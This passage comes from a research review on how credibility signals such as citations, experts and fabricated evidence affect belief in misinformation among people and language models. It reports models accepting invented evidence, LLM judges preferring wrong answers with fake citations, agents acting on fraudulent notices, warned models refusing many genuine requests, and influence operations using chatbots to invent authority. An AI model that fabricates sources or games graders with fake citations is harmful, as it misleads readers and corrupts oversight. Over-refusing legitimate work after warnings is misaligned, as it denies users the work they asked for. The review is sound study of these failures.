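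Quoting scientists also had no significant effect on belief among readers with low trust in science, with an average change of only 0.06 standard deviations. In the first experiment, these readers rated the activists' version 3.90 and the scientists' version 3.82. They already found the false claim believable without the scientists, so they weren't resisting it. The scientific version had no overall effect on sharing in that experiment either, and 76% of people voted to send the article to a class of students. It increased sharing in the next two experiments.

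References significantly increased trust on only three of Li and Aral's nine topics: jobs lost to AI, civilian oversight of the police and policies against inflation. The effects were not significant for gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. Readers' firm opinions might explain some of these nonsignificant results, but probably not the one for vaccines, where the topic was how often adults need them. Each topic also had far fewer ratings than the whole experiment, so some effects may have been too small to detect.

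| Experiment | What differed | Signal varied alone? | Researchers chose false claims? | Effect on trust or belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Citations | Almost | No | Small gain, uncertain for random citations |
| Li and Aral | Reference links | Yes | No | Gain overall, significant on three of nine topics |
| O’Brien and colleagues | Scientists or activists, studies and style | No | Yes | Gain, except among readers with low trust in science |
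| Lan and colleagues | Performer's title | Yes | Yes | None |

No experiment in the table adds citations, and nothing else, to a false article.

### Human and AI authors

Several experiments have tested whether people believe AI-written misinformation more than misinformation written by people. The largest, *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (Stefkovics and Gere, 2026), surveyed about 27,000 people in 27 European countries in May and June 2025. Each person judged four true and four false short news items about the war between Russia and Ukraine. GPT-4o had written two of the true items and two of the false ones. The researchers did not tell participants until the end that AI had written any of the items.

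People rated how real the items seemed on a four-point scale, giving true items an average of 2.60 and false ones 2.15. They rated 34% of the false items "mostly" or "completely" real. Whether an AI or a human wrote the item mattered much less, with averages of 2.40 for AI-written items and 2.34 for human-written ones. In countries that don't border Russia or Ukraine, false items averaged 2.19 when written by AI and 2.14 when written by humans, and the gap was the same size in countries that do. Willingness to share also barely differed (1.86 against 1.84).

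This study compares items written by GPT-4o and by humans, and does not isolate the effect of credibility signals. GPT-4o added detail to a headline to write each short item, which came with an artificial picture, while the human-written items came with photographs. The researchers did not control how many experts, statistics or sources each item contained. GPT-4o may have added more of these, as GPT-3 did in Zhou and colleagues' news items, but a less convincing picture could have cancelled out their effect. The result also depends on a small set of items about one war.

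Earlier comparisons produced conflicting results. Stefkovics and Gere cite work by Spitale and colleagues, in which people were more likely to accept false posts by GPT-3 than false posts by humans. They also cite Bashardoust and colleagues, whose participants found AI-written false news about COVID-19 less accurate than human-written false news but were about equally willing to share both. These studies also compare AI and human authors, so differences in credibility signals might explain the conflict.

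*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 1,223 Americans read a misleading article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. ChatGPT had written most of the article, and only the author's name varied between readers. The article influenced people's opinions, with no significant difference between those who saw ChatGPT's name on it and those who saw "Alex Kennedy". Kennedy had no title or employer, so this result provides little evidence about named experts.

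The article in the second experiment contained made-up experts and statistics, including a professor who had supposedly found that tax incentives raised innovation by 30%. Relative to a control group, it had a larger effect than the first article. But the control text also changed, and no participants read the misleading article without the experts, so it is unknown how much the experts added to the effect.

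### Warnings and corrections

Spearing and colleagues also tested ways to protect readers. Before the article, some people read a warning that AI systems can repeat human biases and invent facts. In the second experiment, the warning added that AI tools can invent studies and attach them to real or fake experts. Other people read a short correction after the article that outlined the main criticisms of the theory and said fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading. A third group received both.

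The warning lowered people's trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence in either experiment. In the second, the estimated reduction was 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the correction. Only the correction's effect was significant, but it was not significantly larger than the warning's, so the experiment doesn't establish that corrections work better than warnings. Together they had an effect of about 0.65, calculated from the published test, and readers who received both had opinions similar to those of the control group. Spearing and colleagues say the combination eliminated the article's influence, but their statistical evidence for this is weak.

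In the first experiment, ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes had no detectable effect when it appeared after the article. The researchers suggest that readers who distrusted the source still lacked the knowledge to see what was wrong with its arguments. The correction gave them some of that knowledge.

A reminder to think critically may also help. In the fourth experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, some people first listed three occasions when someone needed to think for themselves instead of trusting a source blindly. They rated the false article 3.23, compared with 3.54 for people who had listed interesting landscapes. The exercise worked about equally well whether or not the article quoted scientists. Listing ways in which science has helped humanity made no significant difference.

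None of these experiments measured belief in true articles, so people may have become more suspicious of those as well.

### Teaching people how misinformation persuades

Source checklists can fail when a model supplies its own experts and statistics. Guo, Ye and colleagues (October 2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, taught people common persuasion strategies instead. They drew on 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. GPT-4o labelled the tactics in each claim, and the researchers sorted the tactics into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of claims. Fact-checkers had rated only 4.3% of the claims true, so the 65% figure can't show whether appeals to authority are more common in false claims than in true ones.

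A July 2026 experiment had 749 American adults rate how believable 20 claims were, from 1 to 7. Seven claims were true, and GPT-4o had written the 13 false ones. Beforehand, one group learned about the 13 kinds of strategy, practised spotting them, and read a reminder that using one doesn't make a claim false. Another group had no lesson, and the rest received either part of the lesson or a prompt to think about accuracy.

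The full lesson did not significantly widen the gap between each person's average ratings of true and false claims, which was the main outcome. The gap was 0.23 points wider than with no lesson (p = 0.39), but the sample was small for an effect of this size. A rough calculation puts the true effect between a loss of 0.1 points and a gain of 0.6, so the lesson may still have a modest benefit.

The gain was 0.42 points for claims on unfamiliar topics and 0.04 for those on familiar ones. The researchers planned this comparison in advance, but people reported their familiarity after the lesson, and the lesson could have affected their answers. Average belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in every group, so the lesson did not make people more suspicious in general. In the groups that studied the strategies, 15% of people dropped out, compared with 8% in the other groups, and those who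 stayed may have been more motivated. The lesson covered all 13 kinds of strategy together, so it is unclear whether learning about appeals to authority helped.

Guo and colleagues gave the same lesson to GPT-4o-mini and had it rate claims while simulating American adults. The gap between its ratings of true and false claims grew by 1.29 points, more than five times the human gain. The simulation therefore overestimated how much the lesson would help people.

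## Experiments on language models as readers

When a request presents evidence, the model has to decide how much weight to give it. Experiments show that well-written invented evidence can make models rate false claims as believable, and that models acting as judges often prefer wrong answers with fake citations to correct ones. But a citation doesn't always make a model more trusting. In the largest test, all seven models made more errors about true claims when an invented citation came with them. Warnings make models more careful with false information, but in the one study that measured the effect on genuine requests, they also stopped some models from carrying out many of them.

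### True and false claims with real and invented citations

If a model agrees with a gardener who cites a Dutch trial, the citation may have changed its answer, or it might have agreed without it. Researchers can find out which by testing each claim with and without a citation. They can also include true claims to check whether the model rejects claims indiscriminately.

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) introduces AuthorityBench, a benchmark of 110,282 claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine, half of them true. Each claim appears with a real citation, with an invented one and with none. Pairing true and false claims with real and invented citations gives four combinations of about 55,000 prompts each. The researchers ran three small models on the full set and four others on a sample of 15,000. They gave another model, Qwen3-8B, the correct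 answers and had it mark whether each reply contained a hallucination.

With this design, different reactions to a citation leave different patterns of error.

| Reaction to the citation | Errors on true claims | Errors on false claims |
|---|---|---|
| The model trusts the claim more | Fall | Rise |
| The model trusts the claim less | Rise | Fall |
| The model gets worse at telling true from false | Rise | Rise |

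The next table shows what happened when the citation was invented.

| Model | Error rate on true claims | Change from no citation, in points | Errors on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | +22.3 | Fell |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 37.3% | +19.6 | Fell |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | +15.0 | Fell |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | +10.2 | Rose |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | +3.8 | Rose |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | +3.7 | Rose |
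| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | +3.2 | No clear change |

No model shows the pattern that simple deference would produce. The first three seem to have become more likely to reject any claim with a citation, while Phi-4 and the two Gemma models got worse at both tasks. Khurana and colleagues describe the errors on true claims as models denying correct facts under the pressure of authority. A general tendency to reject cited claims is a simpler explanation for the first three, since deference to authority would make a model more likely to accept a true claim.

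It is uncertain whether Claude belongs in that group. The paper reports that Claude's errors on false claims fell by 6.5 points, but doesn't make clear whether they fell from its error rate on false claims (17.0%) or on all claims (24.7%). If it was the second, its error rate on false claims rose slightly, to about 18%. An error on a true claim may also be something other than a denial. A model could accept the claim but describe the findings of a paper that doesn't exist, and Qwen3-8B might mark that as a hallucination too. Two researchers labelled 1,500 replies by hand and agreed with each other on 90.7% of them, but this doesn't show how often Qwen3-8B's labels matched theirs.

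The paper also states that true claims with invented citations were the worst combination for every model, but its figures contradict this for two of them. Without a citation, Gemma 3 4B got 42.2% of false claims wrong and DeepSeek V3.2 got 19.4%, both higher than their rates in the table.

Real citations increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points for GPT 5.4 mini. However, "real" meant only that the cited work existed. The researchers did not choose works that supported the claims, and about half came from a different subject. The benchmark can therefore show whether a source's existence matters, but not how a model treats a true claim with a source that supports it.

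The effect was strongest in general knowledge, where Llama misjudged 77.9% of true claims with invented citations, Claude Haiku 4.5 misjudged 77.4% and GPT 5.4 mini 68.9%. It was weakest in law. But the claims also differed in form. Those in general knowledge were short factual sentences, while those in science and medicine joined an exam question to an answer. An academic citation also looks out of place after an everyday fact. Mismatched citations made a large difference in law, where DeepSeek V3.2 misjudged 7.0% of claims with a legal citation and 35.7% of claims with a citation from another subject. This too fits the idea that odd citations make models more likely to reject a claim.

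The journal's prestige hardly mattered. Error rates for invented citations to elite and obscure journals differed by at most 3.7 points, and neither type consistently had the higher rate. The way the citation fitted into the sentence mattered more, changing the error rate by 4 to 17 points depending on the model.

### Fabricated supporting evidence

A request can include a description of what the evidence supposedly shows, as well as a citation. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 4,800 false claims that GPT-4.1 made by distorting real news articles. They had language models write supporting evidence for each claim and revise it over several rounds to make it more believable. Six models then rated their belief in the claims from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings for the subtlest third of the claims.

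| Model | No evidence | Unrevised evidence | Evidence after three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

Crude evidence had little effect and even slightly lowered GPT-5's belief in the claims. Revised evidence moved every model from doubt to belief. It was longer than the first drafts and more often contained dates and named sources. Only about a quarter of the revised pieces named any of the five well-known news organisations that the researchers searched for, and about 5% named one of five leading journals. Famous names therefore can't explain most of the effect, although other sources may have appeared.

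The researchers also tested 250 false claims from existing collections of real misinformation, all of which GPT-4.1 could recognise as false. GPT-5's accuracy was 0.960 without evidence and 0.940 with unrevised evidence. It fell to 0.588 after two rounds of revision and to 0.544 after five. The accuracy of the older Qwen2.5-72B fell from 0.984 to 0.568 and then 0.532. A rating of 3, the midpoint, counted as correct, so after two rounds GPT-5's ratings leaned towards belief for 41% of the false claims.

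This large fall does not clearly show that GPT-5 was being gullible. Its instructions were to say whether it believed the claim "based on the provided evidence", and it could not look anything up. Two misinformation experts, asked to avoid searching, rated 89.5% of a sample of the evidence as at least moderately credible. The test also contained only false claims. A good reader should believe a claim more after seeing good evidence for it, so researchers would have to include true claims with genuine evidence to find out whether GPT-5 can tell them from the false ones.

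Wan and colleagues also asked for advice on 800 questions related to the claims, such as whether to get vaccinated. They chose the questions from cases where the evidence had already changed GPT-5's verdict on the claim, and report that the evidence changed GPT-5's advice in only 29% of them. The share would probably be lower across all the claims.

The paper concludes that larger models can be more susceptible, because the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model gave higher ratings than the 32-billion one. But the larger model also gave higher ratings before it saw any evidence, and its rating rose less (1.29 points against 1.79). The comparison of Qwen-turbo with and without reasoning is more convincing, because both versions started at about the same rating and the reasoning version ended 0.69 points higher. The researchers suggest that reasoning models focus more on whether an argument is consistent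 than on whether its premises are true.

GPT-5's scores also varied by subject, averaging 3.21 for health and 4.08 for sports when the subtlest false claims came with evidence that had been revised three times. The researchers think safety training covers health more thoroughly. Requests for health misinformation may therefore meet more resistance than these averages suggest.

### Kinds of source

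Researchers have studied whether models prefer authoritative sources since at least 2023. In *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns*, Bian, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and two open models, Vicuna and Alpaca, texts asserting falsehoods such as that water is highly toxic. They wrote each text in four styles: a tweet, a blog post, a news report and a research paper. ChatGPT's accuracy on direct questions about the falsehoods fell from over 95% to 32.9% after it read one of the texts. All three models did worst after the research paper and best after the tweet.

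A research paper differs from a tweet in length, detail and vocabulary as well as authority, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of authority. It also tested models that are now very old. Perhaps more usefully, Bian and colleagues also found that when they gave the models texts on both sides of a debate, the models' opinions stayed close to what they had been without any text.

Newer work supports the broad finding. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, gave Qwen3, an open model with 30 billion parameters, misleading texts from sources at three levels of credibility, from low (including friends) to high (including academic papers and famous news outlets). The model was less accurate when the source had more authority. The drop was smaller on facts where the model could also answer related questions, so a model may be easier to mislead about subjects it knows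 only superficially. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tested four levels of expertise in science, law and medicine, and found that models gave more weight to endorsements from people with more expertise.

These results seem to conflict with AuthorityBench, in which prestige made no difference. One possible explanation is that models are influenced by whether a claim comes from a friend or a scientist, or from a tweet or a paper, but only slightly by which journal published the paper. The tasks also differ. Xu and colleagues' texts argued for a wrong answer at some length, while an AuthorityBench prompt contained just a claim with an author, journal and year.

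### What models say and what they do

A model that doubts a claim may still act on it. *Beyond Belief*, the October 2026 paper that compared credibility ratings for genuine information and misinformation, also tested this with 196 false notices on topics such as payments, passwords and schedule changes. Five models first rated each notice from 1 to 7. A user then asked the model to follow the notice's instructions, using simulated tools for payments, web forms, messages and calendars.

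| Model | Acted on notices it had rated 3 or lower | Acted on all false notices, after rating them | Acted on all false notices, without rating them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 75% | 98% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73% | 83% | 91% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 67% | 72% | 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27% | 29% | 48% |

Asking the models to rate the notices first made four of them more careful. On average, models acted on 15 percentage points more of the false notices when they hadn't rated them. An experiment that asks a model what it believes before testing what it does will therefore make the model look safer than it is in normal use.

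The user's request mattered more than the notice's credibility. In a follow-up, users forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, without telling it what to do. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level, though correct actions on genuine notices fell by about as much. When the researchers instead added obvious signs of a scam to the notices, the average rating fell by almost a full point, but harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points.

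Some of these actions were more reasonable than others. Gemini never sent money or passwords in response to a false notice, but it acted on 48% of the false notices about schedules, places and procedures, despite giving them an average rating of only 1.70. The models could not check such details, and mistakenly changing a calendar entry usually does less damage than paying a fraudster. The scoring also did not distinguish between acting with a warning and acting without comment.

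Although the notices contained no citations, the experiment is relevant to misinformation requests, which also combine a doubtful claim with an instruction. A model might rate the Dutch trial a 2 and then write the newsletter anyway because the gardener asked for it. If so, the ratings in Wan and colleagues' study wouldn't predict what a model writes. Safeguard audits directly test whether a model refuses.

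### Models that grade answers

Developers often use one model to grade the answers of another, to compare models and to train them. If the grading model rewards fake references, a model trained on its grades could learn to invent them. Researchers disagree about how large this problem is, partly because they have tested different things.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that fake citations help wrong answers. The researchers took 500 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and had a model rewrite the incorrect one with invented studies, institutions and scholarly jargon. The correct answer had none of these. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Gemma 4 26B only 51.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

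The paper doesn't report how often the judges were right about the original answers, so some of these errors may have nothing to do with citations. For a rough comparison, a second test in the same paper used the same source of questions but made the wrong answers sound confident and the correct ones hesitant. Claude chose correctly 99.0% of the time, and the other two judges about 93%. The questions were therefore probably not too hard, and the invented authority seems to account for most of the errors in the first test. It is unclear how much of the effect came from citations and how much from jargon.

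Other studies made smaller changes to the answers being judged. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, added an invented book reference to one of two finished answers and recorded whether the judge's verdict changed. This better isolates the reference's effect, but a changed verdict could also mean that the judge detected the fake and marked the answer down. *The Silent Judge* (2025) describes an experiment that varied only the label on an answer. GPT-4o favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as a human's, and both over answers labelled as a language model's.

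However, citations don't always help an answer. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) examines how four models judged answers to research questions. More diverse citations raised an answer's chance of winning by 5 to 8 percentage points with all four models. A judge that simply rewarded references should also have preferred longer lists, but the results for the number of citations were mixed, and not significant for two of the models. The content of the answers predicted the models' verdicts better than it predicted those of human judges.

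| | Ye and colleagues | Yin and colleagues | *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the citations | Researchers, using a model to invent them | Researchers, using a model to invent them | The systems that wrote the answers |
| Position | Added to a finished answer | Woven into a rewritten answer | Part of the original answer |
| What else differed | Nothing intended | Jargon and institutions | The whole answer |
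| Did the other answer have citations? | Not as part of the test | No | Often, given the type of question |
| Judges | Six models from 2024 or earlier | Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B | Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Skywork |

Several of these differences could explain the conflict. An invented study worked into an answer looks like evidence on the disputed point, while a reference added at the end may seem unnecessary to the judge. Citations make an answer stand out when the other answer has none, but one more adds little when both cite papers. A real citation may also be less persuasive than an invented one, because whoever invents a study can choose findings that support the answer exactly.

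The choice of judge matters, since Claude and Gemma differed by almost 28 points on the same 500 questions. The other explanations are still guesses. Researchers could test them by adding real or invented references to both correct and incorrect answers, either within the text or at the end, and showing every version to the same judges.

Judges may also give too little weight to factual accuracy in general. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, changed one important fact in each of a model's answers, which lowered its score by 13%. Rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. If a judge penalises a false statement so lightly, a wrong answer may need only a small boost from a scholarly tone to win. These results come from 2024 models, and newer judges may be stricter.

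Authority can also influence models that discuss which answer is better. In *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model debated which of two texts was better. One played a member of the general public, and the other played a role such as expert or judge. With GPT-4o on one set of texts, the ordinary participant agreed with the expert's first verdict 70.0% of the time before the discussion and 76.3% after four turns. With DeepSeek R1, agreement rose from 82.5% to 92.5%. The researchers attribute this mainly to the experts sticking to their positions while the ordinary participants were flexible, so a stubborn participant without an authoritative role might have had a similar effect.

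### Which results apply to current models

None of these experiments tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026. The most recent evidence on citations comes from GPT 5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 in AuthorityBench, and from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 in Yin and colleagues' test of judges. The only recent model tested on actions is Gemini 3.6 Flash; the other four models in *Beyond Belief* are small open models from earlier generations. The newest model in the study of fabricated evidence is GPT-5, which newer systems have since replaced. The studies of ChatGPT, Vicuna and GPT-4o are mainly of historical interest.

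Newer models don't always do better. Gemini acted on far fewer false notices than the older models, but GPT-5 was about as easy to persuade with revised evidence as GPT-3.5, and GPT 5.4 mini was among the models most affected by citations in AuthorityBench.

### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to warn the model. *Beyond Belief* tested this by telling models beforehand that they might see misleading information, then measuring how often they acted on both false and genuine notices.

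| Model | False notices acted on, before and after the warning | Genuine requests carried out, before and after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% → 53% | 96% → 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% → 79% | 99% → 97% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% → 52% | 99% → 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% → 7% | 89% → 48% |

Gemini became the safest model but also stopped carrying out almost half of the genuine requests it had handled before. Given 100 false and 100 genuine notices, the warning would prevent 22 harmful actions and 41 useful ones. The balance is much worse in practice because most notices are genuine. If one notice in 100 were false, Gemini would fail to carry out about 185 genuine requests for each harmful action it avoided. Gemma 2 27B achieved a similar reduction in harm while losing far fewer genuine requests.

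Longer warnings with examples of misleading messages worked no better than the short one. Training worked better, at least when the models rated each notice first. After training on 249 false notices and 249 genuine ones, Llama acted on 27.3% of false messages taken from real life, down from 77.5%, and completed 96.6% of genuine requests. Gemma 2 9B's rate of acting on false messages fell from 86.8% to 15.5%, but it also completed fewer genuine requests, 83.9% compared with 97.5% before training. Without the rating step, the trained Llama still acted on 70.9% of the false messages and the trained Gemma on 43.8%, and Llama's results varied a lot between training runs.

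The side effects of the defences against false evidence and fake citations are less certain, because researchers tested these defences only where distrust was the right response. Wan and colleagues had a second model read the evidence and write a warning about its intent. On the subtlest false claims, this raised GPT-5's accuracy from 25.6% to 64.4% when GPT-4.1 wrote the warnings, though GPT-4.1 had also written the false evidence. With warnings from Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy reached only 40.5%. They told the second model to issue a warning if the evidence implied that the claim was true. Genuine evidence for a true claim also implies that the claim is true, so this defence could easily make a model doubt well-sourced facts.

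When Yin and colleagues told judges to watch out for bias towards authority, Claude's accuracy rose from 78.8% to 90.6% and Gemma's from 51.0% to 74.8%. Asking the judge to review its own verdict for bias helped less. Claude corrected 62 of its 106 errors with the warning but only 28 by reviewing its verdicts. In many of the errors that remained after review, it identified the citation as fake and the claim as false but still rated its verdict unbiased. The published figures imply that the warning also turned about three of Claude's correct verdicts into errors. It might cause many more such errors when correct answers also contain citations. In this test only the wrong answers had them, so a judge that always chose the answer without citations would have got a perfect score.

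Asking a model to reconsider its answer helped in Xu and colleagues' experiments as well. On the facts that Qwen3 knew least securely, misleading sources reduced its accuracy by 24.3%, compared with 15.4% when the researchers asked it to reconsider. The reduction was 40.4% when it reasoned step by step before answering. The researchers also trained a model to give the same answer whatever text came before the question. Its accuracy under misleading sources was 63.0%, compared with 41.6% for the better of two ordinary training methods. They acknowledge that a model trained this way might also keep a wrong answer when given a correct source.

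No study here measured how often a defence makes models reject true claims that have genuine, relevant citations. AuthorityBench would be a good starting point because half of its claims are true, but researchers would first need to match those claims with sources that support them. A defence that makes models rely less on citations could harm their judgement of true claims, since they already made more errors on true claims that included a citation.

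The models in the experiments also could not look up sources, so they had to judge the evidence by how it read. With a search tool, a model could look for the gardener's Dutch trial and report finding no record of it. It would then have less need to choose between trusting every citation and doubting them all.

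## What is seen in real use

People who repeat false claims to chatbots often assume the claim is true without mentioning a study or an expert. Organised propagandists invent experts, think tanks and documents, but they often seem to do this themselves and use the model for articles, posts and office work. The wording of constructed requests therefore appears in real use but does not dominate it. The evidence is patchy because propagandists have good reason to hide their requests from researchers.

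### What people playing disinformers asked for

For *Sword and Shield*, Lim, Shi and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 people in Singapore to play a game based on Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy. Groups of five discussed subjects such as euthanasia and foreign workers in an online forum. One player in each group, the disinformer, had to push a set opinion and post at least one falsehood in each of four rounds. Everyone could use a chatbot that lacked the usual safeguards.

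The five disinformers used the chatbot about 100 times. They most often wanted advice on how to play the role (27%), followed by background information (20%) and true facts or statistics (18%). The researchers' list of uses has no category for citations or expert statements. The requests for true facts come closest, because players wanted real figures to distort or mix with false claims. The chatbot's answers weren't always useful. One player asked for life expectancies to falsify, but the chatbot gave figures of 8.0 and 8.5 years, and the player's changes accidentally made them accurate. Another asked for fake news, but the articles were so exaggerated that the player wrote the falsehoods unaided. A third made up a career in recruitment to support claims about jobs, a form of invented expertise that needs no reference.

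The game gave players little reason to ask for citations. They wrote short forum comments, where GPT-3 also added few credentials, and argued mostly about opinions. They also didn't need to persuade the chatbot with supposed evidence, since it had no safeguards to overcome. However, all players received a guide to persuasion based partly on the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles, which include authority. The game shows that someone can use a chatbot to deceive without asking it for sources, though five people in a game can't show what real propagandists do.

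### Questions that assume a false claim

Some users ask questions that assume a false claim is true without offering evidence for it. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025), in *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, looked for such questions in WildChat and another public log of chatbot conversations. They inspected more than 26,000 conversations and found 309 user messages containing misinformation. The false claim was explicit in 109 of these and assumed in the other 200, for instance in a question about how far from a 5G tower one should live to avoid radiation.

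These messages averaged 19 tokens, or perhaps 15 words, compared with about 155 words for the requests that GPT-3.5 wrote for Hussain and colleagues. The researchers identified five patterns in messages from chatbots and social media. In one, which resembles the constructed requests, the writer adds plausible support for the claim, such as a doctor's supposed opinion that ADHD medication is a suitable treatment for depression. The other patterns are a direct question about whether the claim is true, a false statement presented as fact, a hidden assumption, and a personal or emotional story.

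GPT-4 rewrote the same false claims in all five ways so that the patterns could be compared. Hidden assumptions misled models most, with about 60% of replies passing on the misinformation. In this test, presenting supposed evidence for a claim was less effective than taking the claim for granted. Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the result. Llama 3.1 70B answered 81.8% of direct questions about the claims correctly, but reinforced the falsehood in 57% of its replies to messages that assumed it. GPT-4 did so in 37.3% of its replies and OpenAI's o1 in 25.8%. Newer models may do better.

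Guo, Xu and Ritter estimate that about 1 in 500 WildChat conversations relates to misinformation, 20 times the share assumed in the earlier example of a vocabulary filter. If the filter were as accurate on these conversations as in the example, about 15% of its flags would be right instead of 0.9%. It would probably be less accurate, because a question that only assumes a false claim need not contain words such as "citations" or "verify". WildChat users also agreed to share their chats, so the logs are a poor place to look for professional propagandists.

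For *Just Asking Questions* (2025), FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues posed as curious users and asked leading chatbots about nine conspiracy theories in November 2024. Some questions were neutral, and others assumed that the theory was true. Safeguards varied greatly between chatbots and between theories, and companies seemed especially careful about racist theories. The researchers based the style of their questions partly on how conspiracy believers had described their beliefs in an earlier experiment, but the study doesn't measure how often people use such wording with chatbots, only how chatbots respond to it.

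### False authority in influence operations

AI companies publish reports on some of the accounts they ban, including those that run influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. They rate the reach of these campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from category 1, for content that stayed in one community on one platform, to category 6.

The International Burke Institute is perhaps the most elaborate example of false authority. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), people very likely in Russia used ChatGPT to promote this supposed think tank in Israel. Its website claimed scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky as experts and published an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the site's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere,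 some under the wrong name. The site credited an article on migration to an Australian professor of food science. The research was real, so checking only that it existed would not have exposed the deception.

The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts that linked to the site, and told it to hide signs that they were Russian speakers. OpenAI's models wrote none of the site's articles or country reports. Most of the social media posts got few views, although related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of category 3.

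In a second case, from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user probably based in Russia had ChatGPT write commentary on African politics. Many of the articles appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. Godsin's name was on 53 articles, but OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's national research database, and his author photo matched a St Petersburg law student's profile. The campaign's largest Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers, but the campaign rated at the low end of category 4 because of the articles on news sites. OpenAI doesn't report that ChatGPT invented Godsin, though the user did ask it to write like a human journalist.

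Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations, including one by a French advertising agency that used Claude to write and rewrite stories for about 70 fake news sites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. More than 250 fake accounts on X promoted the articles, but few real people seem to have responded. Anthropic rated the operation category 2.

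Both companies also describe cases in which the model worked more directly on the false evidence or on the content around it.

| Operators | False or borrowed authority | What they used the model for | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state-aligned institutions | False claims credited to the research institutes CSIS, Brookings and RAND | Planning campaigns and writing content | Category 3 |
| Turkish technology company | Dossiers of invented allegations against a Malaysian politician | Revising the dossiers | Category 2 |
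| People working for Russian state media | Unverified claims presented as confirmed | Writing articles, in one case without the model's warnings | Established news outlets |
| Supporters of an alleged cult leader in Argentina | An article supposedly refuting a magazine's report | Editing the article and writing comments that cited it | Low end of category 4 |
| Scammers posing as lawyers | Fake bar association cards and registration records | Making the documents | Possibly thousands of dollars from individual victims, though OpenAI could not verify this |

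By a rough count, six of Anthropic's nine cases involved invented or borrowed authority. In the other three, the operators relied more on ordinary or familiar voices. They posed as grassroots supporters in Kenya, impersonated an Iranian activist, and wrote simple, emotional stories for villagers in Bangladesh.

Many requests from such users have nothing to do with evidence. The accounts in one case from OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked for code to automate logins, help formatting data and polished work reports. A filter for "primary sources" would not catch these requests.

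Companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says that its cases are not typical misuse. A fake think tank makes a more interesting report than a request for a false post with three references, so elaborate false authority is probably less common than the published cases suggest. These cases also cover little of what happens on other companies' models. The group in OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) made videos with competitors' tools. In another case, ChatGPT refused to help a Chinese user plan a campaign against a Japanese politician, but the user later asked it to edit a progress report on the same campaign. Bans may also partly explain the low reach of many operations, since Anthropic stopped several before they could build an audience.

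### AI-generated misinformation on X

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) studied 82,076 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025. Each post had at least one Community Note, a correction by other users, that raters with differing views had found helpful. Based on these notes, the language model Gemma 3 classified 6,024 posts (7.3%) as AI-generated because a note indicated that they contained AI-made content. Gemma 3 also classified the posts by topic and rated their believability.

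| Share of posts | AI-generated | Other misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| No attached image or video | 12.6% | 30.2% |
| About entertainment | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| About health | 3.8% | 11.2% |
| Low believability | 76.8% | 61.5% |
| Medium believability | 16.9% | 32.6% |

Gemma rated about 6% of posts in each group as highly believable. It was told that users had flagged every post as misleading, which may have lowered its ratings. The ratings are therefore more useful for comparing the groups than for judging how many people would believe a post.

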